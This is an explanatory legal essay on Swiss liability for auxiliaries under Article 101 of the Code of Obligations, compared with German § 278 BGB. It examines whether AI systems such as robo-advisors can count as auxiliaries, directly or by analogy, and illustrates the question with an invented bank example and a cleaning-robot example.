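# Swiss liability for auxiliaries (Article 101 of the Code of Obligations) and AI systems

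## What does Article 101 make a debtor answer for, and where does AI leave a gap?

Article 101 of the Swiss Code of Obligations makes a party to a contract liable for damage that helpers cause while performing the contract for that party. The Code (Obligationenrecht, abbreviated OR in German and CO in French and English) is the Swiss statute on contract and tort. Its formal English title is the *Federal Act on the Amendment of the Swiss Civil Code* (1911), because it forms the fifth part of the Civil Code. Swiss lawyers call the party who owes a performance the debtor and the party who can demand it the creditor, even when what is owed is not money. A surgeon who owes a patient an operation, for example, is a debtor. The helper is called an auxiliary (Hilfsperson), or an "associate" in the English translation.

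Parliament wrote Article 101 with people in mind, but firms now give some of the same work to software. *Die Rechtsfigur des Erfüllungsgehilfen im digitalen Zeitalter* (Lohmann and Preßler, 2021), a comparison of Swiss and German law, gives the examples of robots that look after patients, expert systems that diagnose disease and "robo-advisors" that recommend investments. Swiss lawyers disagree on whether Article 101 covers such systems. How much the disagreement matters depends on what the rule adds to the rest of contract law.

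### The conditions of liability

Article 101 of the *Federal Act on the Amendment of the Swiss Civil Code* covers liability for auxiliaries in three paragraphs. Under paragraph 1, a person who delegates the performance of an obligation, or the exercise of a contractual right, to an associate "such as a member of his household or an employee" must compensate the other party for damage the associate causes in carrying out the task, even if the person was entitled to delegate. Paragraph 2 allows the parties to limit or exclude this liability in advance, and paragraph 3 restricts such agreements in two situations.

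Article 101 applies only if the debtor used an auxiliary, a term that courts read broadly. In decisions quoted under Article 101 by the legal database Omnilex, it covers any natural or legal person who performs or helps to perform the obligation with the debtor's consent. The helper need not be the debtor's subordinate and may be technically and economically independent. Courts have applied the term to an estate agent whose sales description promised habitable space, a company that received and scanned a customer's post, and a tenant's spouse. Citing a decision of the Bundesgericht (Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court), they reason that whoever has the advantage of performing through a helper should also bear the disadvantages.

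The rule does not cover one kind of helper, the substitute. Under a mandate, a contract to look after another's affairs, the agent may sometimes pass a task to a substitute, who takes it over independently. The Tribunal cantonal du Valais, in *Responsabilité du mandataire* (2017), dealt with an architect who had validly delegated work to specialists acting autonomously in their own fields. The architect answered only for the care taken in choosing and instructing them, and so escaped liability. The distinction between a substitute and an auxiliary can be hard to draw. In another decision that Omnilex quotes, a company had its employees contact potential buyers of shares. The court classed one employee as an auxiliary, not a substitute, because the employee worked under instructions and not in their own name, and because the company had brought in unqualified staff to handle more business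 rather than to give its customers better expertise.

The auxiliary must also have been performing the debtor's obligation or exercising the debtor's right. Performing an obligation is the usual case. A tenant who shares a flat with a spouse exercises a right through that spouse, and owes the landlord compensation if the spouse damages the flat. The damage must result from carrying out the task, not merely occur while the auxiliary is doing it. One court attributed a superior's harassment of a direct subordinate to the employer, because the employer had entrusted the superior with protecting the subordinate's personality rights. The same court reasoned that harassment by a colleague of equal rank has nothing to do with the tasks the employer assigned.

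The wording of paragraph 1 requires nothing more, but courts and scholars have added a condition called hypothetical reproach (hypothetische Vorwerfbarkeit). Under this condition, the debtor is liable only if the auxiliary's act would have been blameworthy had the debtor done it. Lohmann and Preßler cite BGE 119 II 337 and BGE 130 III 591 as authority for the test. BGE is the official series of the Bundesgericht's leading decisions.

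### Where hypothetical reproach came from

The condition makes up for a reference to fault that was dropped from the statute. Under Article 115 of the 1883 Code of Obligations, the debtor answered for the *fault* of family members under the debtor's authority, of employees and of workers. The present text refers only to the *damage* an auxiliary causes. Lohmann and Preßler found no explanation for the change in the legislative materials. The government's dispatch to parliament gave only the aim of aligning the article more closely, in wording and substance, with an employer's liability in tort under Article 55.

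Article 55 was an awkward model for Article 101, because it lets an employer defeat a claim by proving due care and Article 101 contains no such defence. Read literally, the new rule therefore made a debtor liable for any damage a helper caused, even if nobody could have avoided it. A debtor who caused the same unavoidable damage while doing the work in person would have owed nothing. The jurist Andreas von Tuhr protested in 1921 that the drafters had overlooked the difference between the two situations and introduced a novelty decidedly at odds with fairness. He expected the courts to treat the new wording as a drafting mistake and return to the old rule.

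The Bundesgericht's *BGE 46 II 128* (1920), a case about a Zurich timber merchant, provided an early basis for judging a helper's conduct by what the debtor promised. The court held that an employer performing a contract is liable if its employees lack the expertise and care that the other party may expect, under the contract, *of the employer*. On this approach, the helper's personal fault is irrelevant.

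Under this test, delegation leaves the customer no better and no worse off than if the debtor had performed in person. If a removal firm's driver skids on ice that no careful driver could have foreseen and a piano breaks, the firm owes nothing, because the firm's owner would not have been at fault had he been driving. If the driver is an apprentice who does as well as any apprentice could but still packs the piano badly, the firm is liable, because the customer expected a professional removal. The auxiliary's degree of fault can still affect the amount of damages. In the same 1920 decision, the Bundesgericht accepted a reduction where the auxiliary's fault was slight and chance had contributed to the loss.

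It is harder to imagine the debtor in the helper's place when the debtor is a company, which cannot drive a van or examine a patient. Lohmann and Preßler explain that the test is then whether the act fell short of the standard of care that the other party could expect in good faith. This version of the test applies to most modern contracts.

### What Articles 97 and 55 leave to Article 101

Without Article 101, a creditor would have to rely on Article 97, the general rule on breach of contract. Under this rule in the Swiss Confederation's *Federal Act on the Amendment of the Swiss Civil Code*, a debtor who fails to perform, or performs badly, must compensate for the damage "unless he can prove that he was not at fault". The creditor must prove the breach, the damage and the causal link between them, while fault is presumed. Article 99 makes the standard more lenient for a debtor who stands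 to gain nothing from the transaction.

The presumption helps the creditor, but the debtor can rebut it, and where a helper did the work, the debtor's own fault can lie only in how the debtor organised the job. A debtor who chose the right person, instructed them properly and supervised the work is not at fault. Article 101 prevents the debtor from escaping liability on that ground. A lawyer does not breach the duty of care merely by leaving research into the facts to a trainee, according to a decision that Omnilex quotes, but the lawyer must still answer for what the trainee did.

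Article 55 belongs to tort law, which covers wrongs even between people who have no contract with each other. It makes employers liable for damage their workers cause, unless the employer proves that it took all due care or that the damage would have occurred even with such care. The British Institute of International and Comparative Law (BIICL), in *Federal Supreme Court 16.3.1964 (Thermostat-case)*, describes a case in which this defence succeeded. An oven manufacturer's electrician wrongly installed a thermostat in a hotel kitchen. The oven overheated and caused a fire that destroyed the kitchen and damaged the hotel. The time limit for contractual claims had passed, so the hotel could rely only on Article 55. The manufacturer proved that it had good reason to trust the electrician, who was experienced, and that it had instructed him properly. Had the hotel sued in contract in time, the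 manufacturer's care in choosing and instructing the electrician would have been irrelevant.

The Bundesgericht's *BGE 70 II 215*, from 1944, went the opposite way. A spectator injured by fireworks sued the organiser in tort alone. The court saw a possible defence for the organiser under Article 55, because the worker might have set off the fireworks at the same distance even after a warning about the spectators nearby. It left the point undecided because the organiser was liable in contract anyway, and the court could apply that ground although the claimant had not invoked it.

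Lohmann and Preßler use the idea of delegation risk to explain why a contracting party gets so much more protection than a stranger. When a debtor brings in a helper, someone the creditor does not know, did not choose and can neither control nor assess takes part in performing the contract. This adds to the ordinary risk of carelessness, which exists even when the debtor performs alone, because the creditor has no means of guarding against this particular helper. The debtor, however, can foresee what might go wrong and take precautions. In their view, the sole purpose of Article 101 is to put the delegation risk on the debtor. On this account, the article is a rule that attributes the helper's act to the debtor, though Swiss scholars dispute its exact legal nature.

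### Excluding liability in advance

Paragraph 2 of Article 101 lets a debtor exclude liability for auxiliaries in advance, even for intent or gross negligence. Article 100 makes such an exclusion void for the debtor's own conduct. A removal firm can therefore agree beforehand that it will not pay if its packers damage a piano through gross negligence, but an owner who does the same must pay regardless of what the contract says.

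The difference matters most for companies. Swiss law treats the acts of a company's governing bodies as the company's own, but ordinary employees, who do most of the work, are auxiliaries. A single contract clause can therefore remove much of the protection that paragraph 1 gives. Lohmann and Preßler describe paragraph 2 as contested and cite criticism of it in the Basler Kommentar, a standard commentary on the Code.

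Under paragraph 3, a clause excluding liability can cover at most minor negligence if the creditor is in the debtor's service, as an employee is, or if the liability arises from a commercial activity under official licence.

### An invented example: the bank and the cautious client

The following case is invented. A client with savings of CHF 100,000 pays a bank for investment advice and agrees with it that no more than 20 per cent should go into shares. The client receives advice to put 70 per cent into shares and follows it. Shares then fall by 40 per cent while the rest of the portfolio keeps its value, leaving the client with CHF 72,000. With 20 per cent in shares, the client would have had CHF 92,000, so the unsuitable advice has cost the client CHF 20,000.

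Suppose first that an employee gave the advice. The employee is an auxiliary whom the bank used to perform its obligation to advise, and the employee caused the loss while carrying out that task. A client who has agreed a limit on shares may expect a bank to respect it, so the conduct also meets the test of hypothetical reproach. The bank owes CHF 20,000, even if it shows that it hired a qualified adviser, trained them and reviewed their files every month.

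Now suppose that an AI system gave the same advice. The bank had selected the system carefully, configured it with the client's limit and monitored its output, but careful monitoring would not have caught the error in time. If Article 101 covers only persons, the client has to rely on Article 97. The advice was a breach, and the law presumes the bank's fault. But the bank rebuts that presumption with its test results, instructions and monitoring records, so the client recovers nothing.

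| Who gave the advice | Bank's own care | Ground of liability if Article 101 covers persons alone | Client recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | Careful | Article 101 | CHF 20,000 |
| Employee | Careless | Articles 97 and 101 | CHF 20,000 |
| AI system | Careful | None | CHF 0 |
| AI system | Careless | Article 97 | CHF 20,000 |

The gap is confined to the third row. A bank that ignored warnings about its system, or never tested it on cautious clients, is liable for its own fault whatever the scope of Article 101. The burden of proof narrows the gap further, since the bank must prove that it took care, and a court could demand a great deal before accepting that it monitored an investment system adequately. It is therefore uncertain how often the third row would occur in practice. But as such systems become more reliable and banks document their supervision better, a larger share of the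 remaining errors will fall in that row.

A careful bank needs no exclusion clause to avoid liability for its AI system's advice, but to avoid liability for its human advisers it must write one into the contract, where the client can at least read it. If banking counts as an activity under official licence, paragraph 3 limits even that clause to minor negligence, and advice so far beyond an agreed limit may well be worse than that.

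A bank's client does not choose the adviser, human or AI, and cannot supervise it or check how it reaches its recommendation. Lohmann and Preßler therefore ask why the debtor's responsibility should depend on whether it entrusted the work to a person or an AI system. If Article 101 is read narrowly to cover only persons, a careful bank could escape liability for bad advice by replacing its advisers with software that makes the same mistakes.

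## Can an AI system be an auxiliary under Swiss law?

A court that wanted to hold the careful bank liable for its AI adviser could apply Article 101 directly, by reading "auxiliary" widely enough to include software. Or it could accept that the word means only persons and extend the rule to software by analogy. Lohmann and Preßler reject direct application and defend the analogy. Several Swiss commentators reject both, and in 2024 the federal government's lawyers advised against adopting the analogy hastily.

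### Direct application

Lawyers interpret a statute by its wording, its place in the legal system, its history and its purpose, and Lohmann and Preßler apply all four to Article 101. In all three official languages, the statute's examples, household members and employees, suggest human beings. In legal usage, however, "person" means anyone with legal capacity, the ability to hold rights and duties, so a company can be an auxiliary too. The wording is hard to extend to anything that is neither a human nor a legal person.

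The argument from the legal system relies on partnerships. A Swiss general partnership (Kollektivgesellschaft) or limited partnership (Kommanditgesellschaft) can act, sue, be sued and face debt collection in its own name, but under the prevailing view it has no legal capacity. Some commentators nevertheless accept these partnerships as auxiliaries. If both these commentators and the prevailing view were right, an entity without legal capacity could be an auxiliary, and software might qualify too. Lohmann and Preßler reply that these commentators seem to assume that the partnerships do have legal capacity. One of them, Koller, expressly writes of partnerships "with legal capacity". Anyone who follows the prevailing view must therefore reject these partnerships as auxiliaries. The simple partnership (einfache Gesellschaft), which by common opinion has no legal capacity, cannot be an auxiliary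 either.

This reasoning rests on what the commentators presuppose, and a court might accept partnerships as auxiliaries for practical reasons without settling their legal nature. Even that would give very little support for treating AI systems as auxiliaries. The Basler Kommentar on Article 101 (Widmer Lüchinger and Wiegand) accepts partnerships because they deal with outsiders as independent entities, whereas an AI system cannot sue, be sued or owe a debt.

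The history of the article supports the same conclusion. The 1883 rule named family members, employees and workers, so it was mainly meant for humans. Its successor replaced the list with a general reference to auxiliaries, which included companies, but Lohmann and Preßler see nothing in the change that extends the rule to things that are not persons.

Only the purpose of Article 101 supports treating software as an auxiliary. If the article exists to make the debtor bear the risk of delegation, it hardly matters whether the helper is a human, a company or a program. Lohmann and Preßler nevertheless do not treat purpose alone as decisive, because the article's wording, its place in the legal system and its history all make legal capacity a necessary part of the term. They add that dropping this requirement from the parallel German rule might not disrupt the rule itself but would seriously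 disrupt the surrounding civil code. The same concern arises in Switzerland, where the legislature works on the principle that an entity is a legal person if and only if it has legal capacity. A court that called a robo-advisor a person under Article 101 would have to explain why it was not a person elsewhere in Swiss law.

Achermann reaches the same result in one sentence of *Von autonomen Fahrzeugen, Robotern und Drohnen*. Writing about liability outside contract, she looks for existing rules that might apply by analogy to people who use self-learning machines. She sets Articles 55 and 101 aside because such machines, on today's understanding, have neither legal personality nor legal capacity. That is a good reason not to apply the articles directly, but a weaker reason not to apply them by analogy, since courts need analogy only where the wording does not fit.

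### Did the legislature leave a gap?

A court can apply a statute by analogy only if the law has a gap and the case is sufficiently like the one the statute covers. A gap exists when the statute is incomplete measured against its own plan, not merely when a judge finds the result unsatisfactory. If the legislature left a case out on purpose, lawyers call the omission a qualified silence, and a court may not fill it.

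Lohmann and Preßler report that, according to Widmer Lüchinger and Wiegand, the legislature deliberately left ordinary machines out of Article 101 (a "qualified silence"), because it knew that businesses used machines and still made debtors liable only for persons. Widmer Lüchinger and Wiegand accept a gap in the law only for technical aids that the legislature could not have considered, such as "robots" and "self-learning algorithms".

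Lohmann and Preßler dispute the first half of this position. They argue that a simple machine created no delegation risk, so the legislature had no reason to deal with it. Factories had machines when parliament passed the article, but that does not show that anyone asked whether a machine could be a helper. They also found no evidence in the legislative history that parliament examined the question and chose to stay silent. Their reading seems better, since a deliberate choice should have left some trace in the record. But this is an argument from missing evidence, and the same materials also don't explain why the drafters dropped the word "fault".

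For self-learning systems the disagreement makes no difference, because both sides accept that there is a gap. It matters for simpler automation. Suppose the bank's robo-advisor does not learn but applies a fixed questionnaire and a table of model portfolios. It may be closer to an ordinary machine than to a self-learning algorithm, and on the Basler Kommentar's view the client might then recover nothing. Widmer Lüchinger and Wiegand also consider how intellectually demanding the machine's function is. Lohmann and Preßler think this is irrelevant, since human auxiliaries range from the unskilled labourer to the highly specialised professional, a description they take from the Basler Kommentar.

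The idea of a technical auxiliary is also older than machine learning. In the second half of the twentieth century, lawyers discussed whether automata, machines and computer programs could count as auxiliaries. Lohmann and Preßler single out the Swiss jurist Karl Spiro's 1984 book on liability for auxiliaries as especially progressive and say it strongly influenced the German debate.

### The government's doubt

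Switzerland's Federal Office of Justice (Bundesamt für Justiz) doubts that there is a gap, for a different reason. In its *Rechtliche Basisanalyse im Rahmen der Auslegeordnung zu den Regulierungsansätzen* (2024), prepared for the government's review of AI regulation, it acknowledges the fear that a debtor could too easily escape liability under Article 97 by proving its own care. But a court can in some cases treat the use of an AI system as itself a breach of the duty of care, so the office does not assume that the law is incomplete. It cites a 2019 article on medical apps and robots by Widmer Lüchinger, who in the Basler Kommentar accepts a gap for self-learning algorithms.

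The office's argument works well against a reckless debtor, such as a bank that lets an untested chatbot manage pensions, but fails against a careful bank whose decision to use the system was reasonable. In *Roboter als Wundertüten*, Lohmann (2017) had already considered this point for liability outside contract, using the example of a household robot that serves a guest cleaning vinegar instead of apple juice. If the host operated, maintained and supervised the robot properly, only the decision to use it can be blamed. Lohmann denies that using an approved robot breaches any duty. Constant supervision would defeat the purpose of having one. A contract can demand more care than a host owes a guest, but a client who agrees to automated advice can hardly call the automation a breach.

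Courts could raise the standard of care until nobody met it. Yacoubian's *Die Haftung des Vertragsschuldners beim Einsatz digitaler Systeme*, a monograph on debtors who perform contracts through robots and software, discusses two German precedents. In 1861 a Munich court treated putting a railway into operation as a breach of care, and in 1974 a Düsseldorf court treated inadequate supervision of a washing machine as one. Yacoubian also discusses the concern that excessive duties of care amount in practice to strict liability. If using an AI system were itself a breach, the debtor might have to pay for an error that no competent professional could have avoided. Article 101 would be milder because the test of hypothetical reproach excludes such errors.

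The Bundesamt für Justiz also describes AI systems as technical aids that belong to the risk sphere of the party using them, which seems to support holding the user liable. But the office names no contractual rule that would make a careful user liable, apart from treating the use of the system as a breach.

It also warns that a hasty analogy to the rules on representatives or auxiliaries could open new gaps in liability, but does not explain how. One such gap might arise under paragraph 2 of Article 101. If an AI system counted as an auxiliary, the debtor might be able to exclude liability for the system's errors more widely than for the debtor's own conduct. Yacoubian treats this as a separate objection to the analogy and examines several correctives, including paragraph 3, a narrow reading of exclusion clauses and judicial control of standard terms. A court could also extend paragraph 1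 to AI systems without paragraph 2, since, as Lohmann and Preßler point out, an analogy need not carry over every consequence of a rule.

### Does the lack of legal capacity rule out an analogy?

Most of the Swiss opposition concerns the likeness between an AI system and a human helper. According to Lohmann and Preßler, those who reject an analogy because AI systems have no legal capacity include Weber and Emmenegger, who wrote on Article 101 in the Berner Kommentar, as well as Büyüksagis and Sidiropoulos. The Bundesamt für Justiz mentions the same difference between AI systems and the people a debtor employs.

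German writers have developed the constitutional side of this objection. They argue that legal capacity makes its holder a participant in legal life, and that treating an AI system as a helper would tacitly give it something like that status, which only the legislature may do. Lohmann and Preßler answer that an analogy extends a rule to a *similar* case and so presupposes that the cases differ. A court that applied Article 101 by analogy would state only that an AI system can function like a helper. This would not enable the system to own property, sign contracts or be sued, and the larger question of its status would remain open.

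A second version of the objection is that an AI system, unlike a human auxiliary, cannot owe damages personally. Lohmann and Preßler reply that Article 101 aims to preserve the debtor the creditor already has, not to supply an additional one. In the bank example, the client can claim CHF 20,000 from the bank whether or not the employee who gave the advice could also be sued, so the employee's legal capacity is irrelevant to the claim.

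This argument is persuasive because it rests on the role of legal capacity in the particular rule. Lohmann and Preßler do not claim that legal capacity is always unnecessary. A representative under Articles 32 and following of the Code concludes contracts for someone else and so takes part in legal transactions, while an auxiliary might do no more than lift a patient or pack a piano. Treating software as a representative would therefore need a separate argument.

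The objection is also somewhat circular, a point that Yacoubian discusses. If AI systems had legal capacity, Article 101 would apply to them directly and nobody would need an analogy. Opponents who reject the analogy because AI systems lack legal capacity are therefore rejecting it for the same reason it is needed. They can still argue that this difference is too important for a court to apply the article by analogy, but they then have to show why it matters to Article 101 in particular.

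### Tools, manufacturers and the limits of the rule

Yacoubian examines nine arguments against the analogy, one of which does not depend on legal capacity. It is that the law treats the risks of persons and things differently. A debtor answers for an employee's mistake without being personally at fault, but can usually escape liability under Article 97 when well-maintained equipment breaks down. On this view, an AI system's errors count as equipment breakdowns.

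In reply to German authors who argue this way, Lohmann and Preßler concede that an AI system is, for now, a thing in the natural world. But the analogy has to settle whether the law should treat it as a thing or like a helper, so the answer must depend on the reasons behind Article 101 rather than on the label. Yacoubian considers three of these reasons for digital systems: whoever gains from the helper should bear the cost, liability encourages prevention, and the debtor is well placed to carry and insure the risk. All three apply to the bank, which saves an adviser's salary, chooses and configures the software, and can spread an occasional loss over thousands of clients, whereas the client has only one portfolio.

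But these reasons also apply to much ordinary equipment. The client does not choose or control the bank's servers or lifts either, and the bank profits from both. Yacoubian discusses this as the objection of sprawling liability. Lohmann and Preßler distinguish delegates from simple aids, which they say do not create a delegation risk. In their view, a court must ask in each case whether the AI system acted as a delegate, which depends on its field of use and the task the debtor gave it. They accept that a court can answer this only after the event.

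That test is imprecise, but asking whether the system carried out the act that the debtor owed makes it more precise. An adviser who checks a recommendation on a spreadsheet gives the advice and uses the spreadsheet as a tool. But if the client answers questions on a screen and receives a portfolio that no employee has seen, the system gives the advice. The difficult cases are in between, such as when an employee approves hundreds of automated recommendations a day without reading them. In that case, the bank might be liable for the employee's carelessness anyway.

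Another objection is that the manufacturer should be liable first, since it designed the system and can correct it. But product liability doesn't cover many contractual losses. As Achermann explains, the Swiss statute makes a manufacturer liable for personal injury and damage to property, but exempts it from liability for defects that nobody could have detected when it put the product on the market. The client who lost CHF 20,000 on shares had neither an injury nor damage to property. The client's contract was also with the bank, which can pursue its supplier under whatever terms the two have agreed.

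### Treating the manufacturer as the auxiliary

If an AI system cannot be an auxiliary because software is not a person, a court might look instead to the company that made it, which has legal capacity. Yacoubian asks whether this company could be the auxiliary, in which case Article 101 would apply directly.

An auxiliary must take part in performing the debtor's obligation. A company that develops a program and sells it to a bank performs its own contract with the bank, but does not take part in advising the bank's clients. The case for treating the supplier as an auxiliary is stronger if it runs the system on its own servers and produces each recommendation at the bank's request. Such a supplier resembles a company that received and scanned a customer's post and that a Swiss court classed as an auxiliary.

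The outcome would then depend on where the software runs. A client could recover from a bank that rents its AI adviser as an online service, but not from one that installs the same system on its own computers. If the bank built the system itself, there would be no outside manufacturer to treat as its auxiliary. Its programmers are auxiliaries, but if they worked carefully and the system still gave bad advice, it is hard to identify anything they did wrong. Clients cannot see these differences, which are irrelevant to them. The manufacturer route can therefore help in individual cases, but it does not close the liability gap.

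### Treating the system as a substitute

Debtors might prefer to compare an AI system to a substitute rather than an auxiliary. Under Article 398 of the Code, an agent must carry out a mandate in person unless the principal allows delegation, circumstances make it necessary or custom permits it. An agent who was entitled to delegate is liable under Article 399 only for failing to choose and instruct the substitute carefully. On this analogy, a bank that chose and instructed its AI system carefully would owe nothing. The client might even be worse off than with no analogy, because under Article 97 the bank may also have to prove that it monitored the system, which Article 399 does not mention.

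Yacoubian considers whether an AI system can be an auxiliary, discussing first the Federal Supreme Court's judgment 4A_305/2021 of 2 November 2021 and then the line between auxiliaries and substitutes. Lohmann and Preßler analysed the same judgment in a 2023 article on performing contracts by algorithm, which the Federal Office of Justice cites. Doctors in principle owe their patients treatment in person. Batache asks in *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Medizin aus haftungsrechtlicher Perspektive* whether the rules on substitutes or those on auxiliaries could apply to medical AI by analogy, and distinguishes systems that support a doctor from systems that replace one.

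One argument against the analogy to the substitute rule is that Article 399 lets the principal assert the agent's claims directly against the substitute, in return for the agent's reduced liability. An AI system owes the agent nothing, so the principal would have no claim to assert. The system's lack of legal capacity matters here because the principal would lose one debtor without gaining another.

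The privilege also makes the most sense where delegation serves the principal, as when an architect brings in an independent specialist. A bank that automates its advice to serve more clients at lower cost is in much the same position as the company whose share-selling employee counted as an auxiliary, not a substitute. A hospital that uses a diagnostic system more accurate than any of its doctors has a better argument for the privilege, since the patient gains from the delegation. But the hospital chose the system, runs it under its own name and charges for the result, and the patient has nobody else to turn to if the diagnosis is wrong.

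### The position in practice

Swiss courts have so far contributed little to this debate among scholars. In its discussion of contractual liability, the Bundesamt für Justiz cites academic writing but no judgment on whether an AI system can be an auxiliary. As of August 2024, it considered the debate on AI in contractual relationships to be at an early stage, knew of no problems in practice and saw no need for legislation.

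## How does German law compare, and by what standard is the machine judged?

Germany's counterpart to Article 101 is § 278 of the German Civil Code (Bürgerliches Gesetzbuch, BGB), which took effect on 1 January 1900. Under § 278, a debtor is liable for the fault of the people it uses to perform an obligation to the same extent as for its own fault. According to Lohmann and Preßler, the German drafters expressly relied on the Swiss rule of 1883. Germany kept that rule's reference to the helper's fault, but Switzerland later dropped it. Much of the German debate about AI therefore concerns whether a machine can be at fault.

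Apart from § 278 BGB, German law leaves the same gap as Swiss law, since § 276 makes debtors liable only for their own intent and negligence. In tort, § 831 gives employers a defence of due care, much as Article 55 does in Switzerland. The legislature created § 278 so that good organisation alone would not excuse a contracting party. Lohmann and Preßler argue that if courts refuse to apply it to AI, the debtor's duty to perform shrinks to a duty to organise.

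### What kind of fault does § 278 attribute?

§ 278 does not specify which duty the helper must have breached. Lohmann and Preßler infer from the rule's function that it must be the duty the debtor owes the creditor, because courts apply § 278 when they examine the creditor's claim against the debtor. A removal firm's packer, for example, promised the customer nothing, so only the firm can breach the removal contract. In the strict legal sense, people can be at fault only for breaching their own duties. Lohmann and Preßler therefore call the helper's "fault" under § 278 fault of a special kind (Verschulden sui generis), meaning that the helper's act fell short of the care the debtor had promised.

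German lawyers usually test a debtor's liability for a helper by imagining that the debtor had done the helper's act. Lohmann and Preßler would instead compare the act directly with the standard of care in the contract, as Swiss law already does when the debtor is a company. They quote the German scholar Tröger's remark that the usual test suits a farrier whose journeyman shoes a horse but explains little when a municipal hospital operator has its doctors transplant a heart. On Lohmann and Preßler's reading, § 278 and Article 101 work the same way despite their different wording.

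It also follows that the helper need not be capable of fault. Opponents point out that § 276 refers to the BGB's provisions on people who cannot be at fault, such as young children. Lohmann and Preßler answer that § 276 needs this reference for tort claims, to which § 278 does not apply. They also argue from the allocation of risk. Suppose a carer unforeseeably becomes delirious during a shift and gives a patient the wrong drug. If § 278 required the helper to be capable of fault, the patient would have no claim against the clinic that brought the carer in.

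Hacker, in *Verhaltens- und Wissenszurechnung beim Einsatz von Künstlicher Intelligenz*, describes this as probably the prevailing view, but cites contrary decisions by the Düsseldorf Higher Regional Court and Bavaria's highest regional court. A German court that followed them would have to explain why a debtor should be liable for a machine but not for a delirious carer. Swiss courts have an easier task, because Article 101 does not mention fault.

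### Can a machine do anything wrong?

The German scholar Klingbeil objected in 2019 that § 278 attributes conduct and fault, and that a machine has neither. Lohmann and Preßler, who report the objection, find the unease understandable but think it counts only against applying § 278 directly. If § 278 is applied by analogy, the system's behaviour can stand in for human conduct. No equivalent of fault is needed if fault under § 278 means only falling short of the promised care.

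According to Hacker, the objection probably arises because an AI system selects the action that scores best under a mathematical function formed in training. It cannot be careless through distraction or choose a course that it rates as worse, so from its own perspective it could not have avoided any harmful act. At most, one could blame the programmer for not training it for the situation. Hacker replies that it is also disputed whether humans could ever have acted otherwise, and that prominent criminal lawyers think the law assumes this ability without proof. The law could make the same assumption about sufficiently autonomous systems.

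Private law probably does not need the argument about free will. Hacker also notes that § 276 measures negligence objectively, by the care that the situation requires. A cleaning firm should therefore not escape liability merely because its robot chose the best action available to it.

### How autonomous must the system be?

Even if fault is no obstacle, § 278 cannot cover every device a debtor uses. Under the prevailing German view, a cleaning firm is not liable if its well-maintained vacuum cleaner explodes and destroys a vase. The customer has to seek compensation from the manufacturer. A minority would apply § 278 by analogy even to undetectable failures of ordinary machines.

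Hacker distinguishes systems by how far they act without human control and adapt to new situations by learning. In his main example, a cleaning robot enters a flat where a €500 vase stands on a table with a base shaped like a tree. In an error that nobody could specifically have foreseen, the robot's neural network classifies the table as a tree further away, so the robot bumps into the table and breaks the vase.

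| Autonomy | Human role | § 278 by analogy? |
|---|---|---|
| Full | None during operation | Yes |
| Medium, in regular use | Intervenes only at isolated points | Yes |
| Medium, in test operation | Corrects the system in many critical situations | Usually not |
| Weak | Guides and checks the system constantly | No |

Where § 278 does not cover the system, the debtor is still liable for a human supervisor's carelessness. A machine is not autonomous just because nobody supervises it. Hacker classes the ordinary cleaning robots of 2018, which followed fixed programs, as merely automated. § 278 also does not cover every failure of an autonomous robot. If the robot explodes because of bad soldering, that is a product risk, for which the manufacturer should be liable, rather than the risk of an independent decision.

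Hacker doubts one common argument for making the debtor pay, that whoever profits from a helper should bear the losses, because customers also profit through lower prices. He thinks the better reason is that the debtor can control the risk more cheaply than the customer, for example by having the system audited or by including the cost of damage in the function that steers its behaviour.

Hacker's test can give a different result from Lohmann and Preßler's when simple automation completely replaces a person. A robo-advisor that applies a fixed questionnaire makes no independent decisions, so under Hacker's criteria a careful bank would not be liable for its errors. Lohmann and Preßler ask whether the debtor delegated the task to the system, however simple it is, so under their test the bank could be liable. Their test fits the purpose of the rule better, since the client has no more control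 over a fixed program than over a learning one. The practical difference may be modest, because a bank can test a fixed program more thoroughly and will more often be negligent if it misses an error.

### Partial legal capacity

Beckers and Teubner (2024), in *Digitale Aktanten, Hybride, Schwärme*, would change the machine's legal status. They report that prevailing German doctrine refuses to apply § 278 because algorithms lack legal capacity. They argue that lawyers must either give AI systems a status of their own or accept a growing number of accidents for which nobody is responsible. They propose liability for algorithmic auxiliaries and partial legal capacity for software, which could then count as an auxiliary without becoming a full legal person. They also want the software's status to be consistent whether it concludes a contract, performs one or harms a stranger.

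Auer's *Rechtsfähige Softwareagenten* (2019) rejected Teubner's earlier proposal of partial legal capacity as neither necessary nor suitable for the risks he identified. It does seem unnecessary, at least for the performance of contracts, because the analogy closes the gap without changing the machine's status. Beckers and Teubner leave the analogy out of the choice they describe. Lohmann and Preßler cite Wagner and Luyken (2020) for the argument that the analogy can overcome the machine's lack of legal capacity.

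German courts could in principle go further than an analogy and grant AI systems partial legal capacity. In 2005 the Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof) recognised the partial legal capacity of associations of flat owners, although no statute expressly provided for it. It called legal capacity a technical category that courts can also find by interpreting a statute. Lohmann and Preßler suggest that if courts may do this, they may certainly take the smaller step of drawing an analogy. The analogy is also easier for a lower court hearing its first AI case, which would only have to accept that two situations are alike. Granting partial legal capacity is a matter for the Bundesgerichtshof, and even that court would have to justify the grant from § 278 itself, which would take as much argument as the analogy.

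Partial legal capacity transfers poorly to Switzerland because Swiss law ties legal capacity to being a person. German law already separates the two. A German civil-law partnership is not a legal person, but it has legal capacity and can be an auxiliary, which its Swiss counterpart, the simple partnership, cannot. Some Swiss writers want to follow the German model and introduce a third category for entities that have legal capacity without being persons, but the category has not become established. A Swiss judge who gave a robo-advisor partial legal capacity would have to rework the law of persons to decide a CHF 20,000 claim against a bank, which already has legal capacity.

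### A human standard or a system standard?

A court that treats an AI system like a helper must still decide how well the system should have performed. Hacker favours a human standard, under which the system's act counts as careless if it would have been careless for a human in the same situation. If a cleaning robot knocks over a plainly visible table and breaks a vase, the cleaning firm must pay €500 for the vase, because a careful cleaner would have avoided the table. If the robot tears a thin film that looks exactly like a plastered stone wall, the firm owes nothing, provided a careful person would not have noticed the film either.

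A good average record is no defence under this standard. Suppose that in a thousand visits, human cleaners carelessly break ten €500 vases, while robots break two that a careful person would not have broken. The firm must still pay €1,000 for those two, but that is €4,000 less than it would owe with human cleaners, so it has a financial reason to use the robots.

That reason disappears where even careful people would fail, because a robot able to recognise the film would protect the customer's wall but save the firm no damages. Hacker therefore considers a system standard, under which the firm is liable only if the robot's whole class falls short of the technical standards that apply at its release or at a later update. This standard allows for the fact that machines and people make different mistakes.

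Hacker nevertheless rejects the system standard for contracts, partly because there were no agreed technical standards for training such systems when he wrote in 2018. That objection may weaken as standards develop, but he also argues that such standards mainly address manufacturers and so belong in product liability. He expects competition and the wish to avoid lawsuits to encourage firms to buy better systems anyway.

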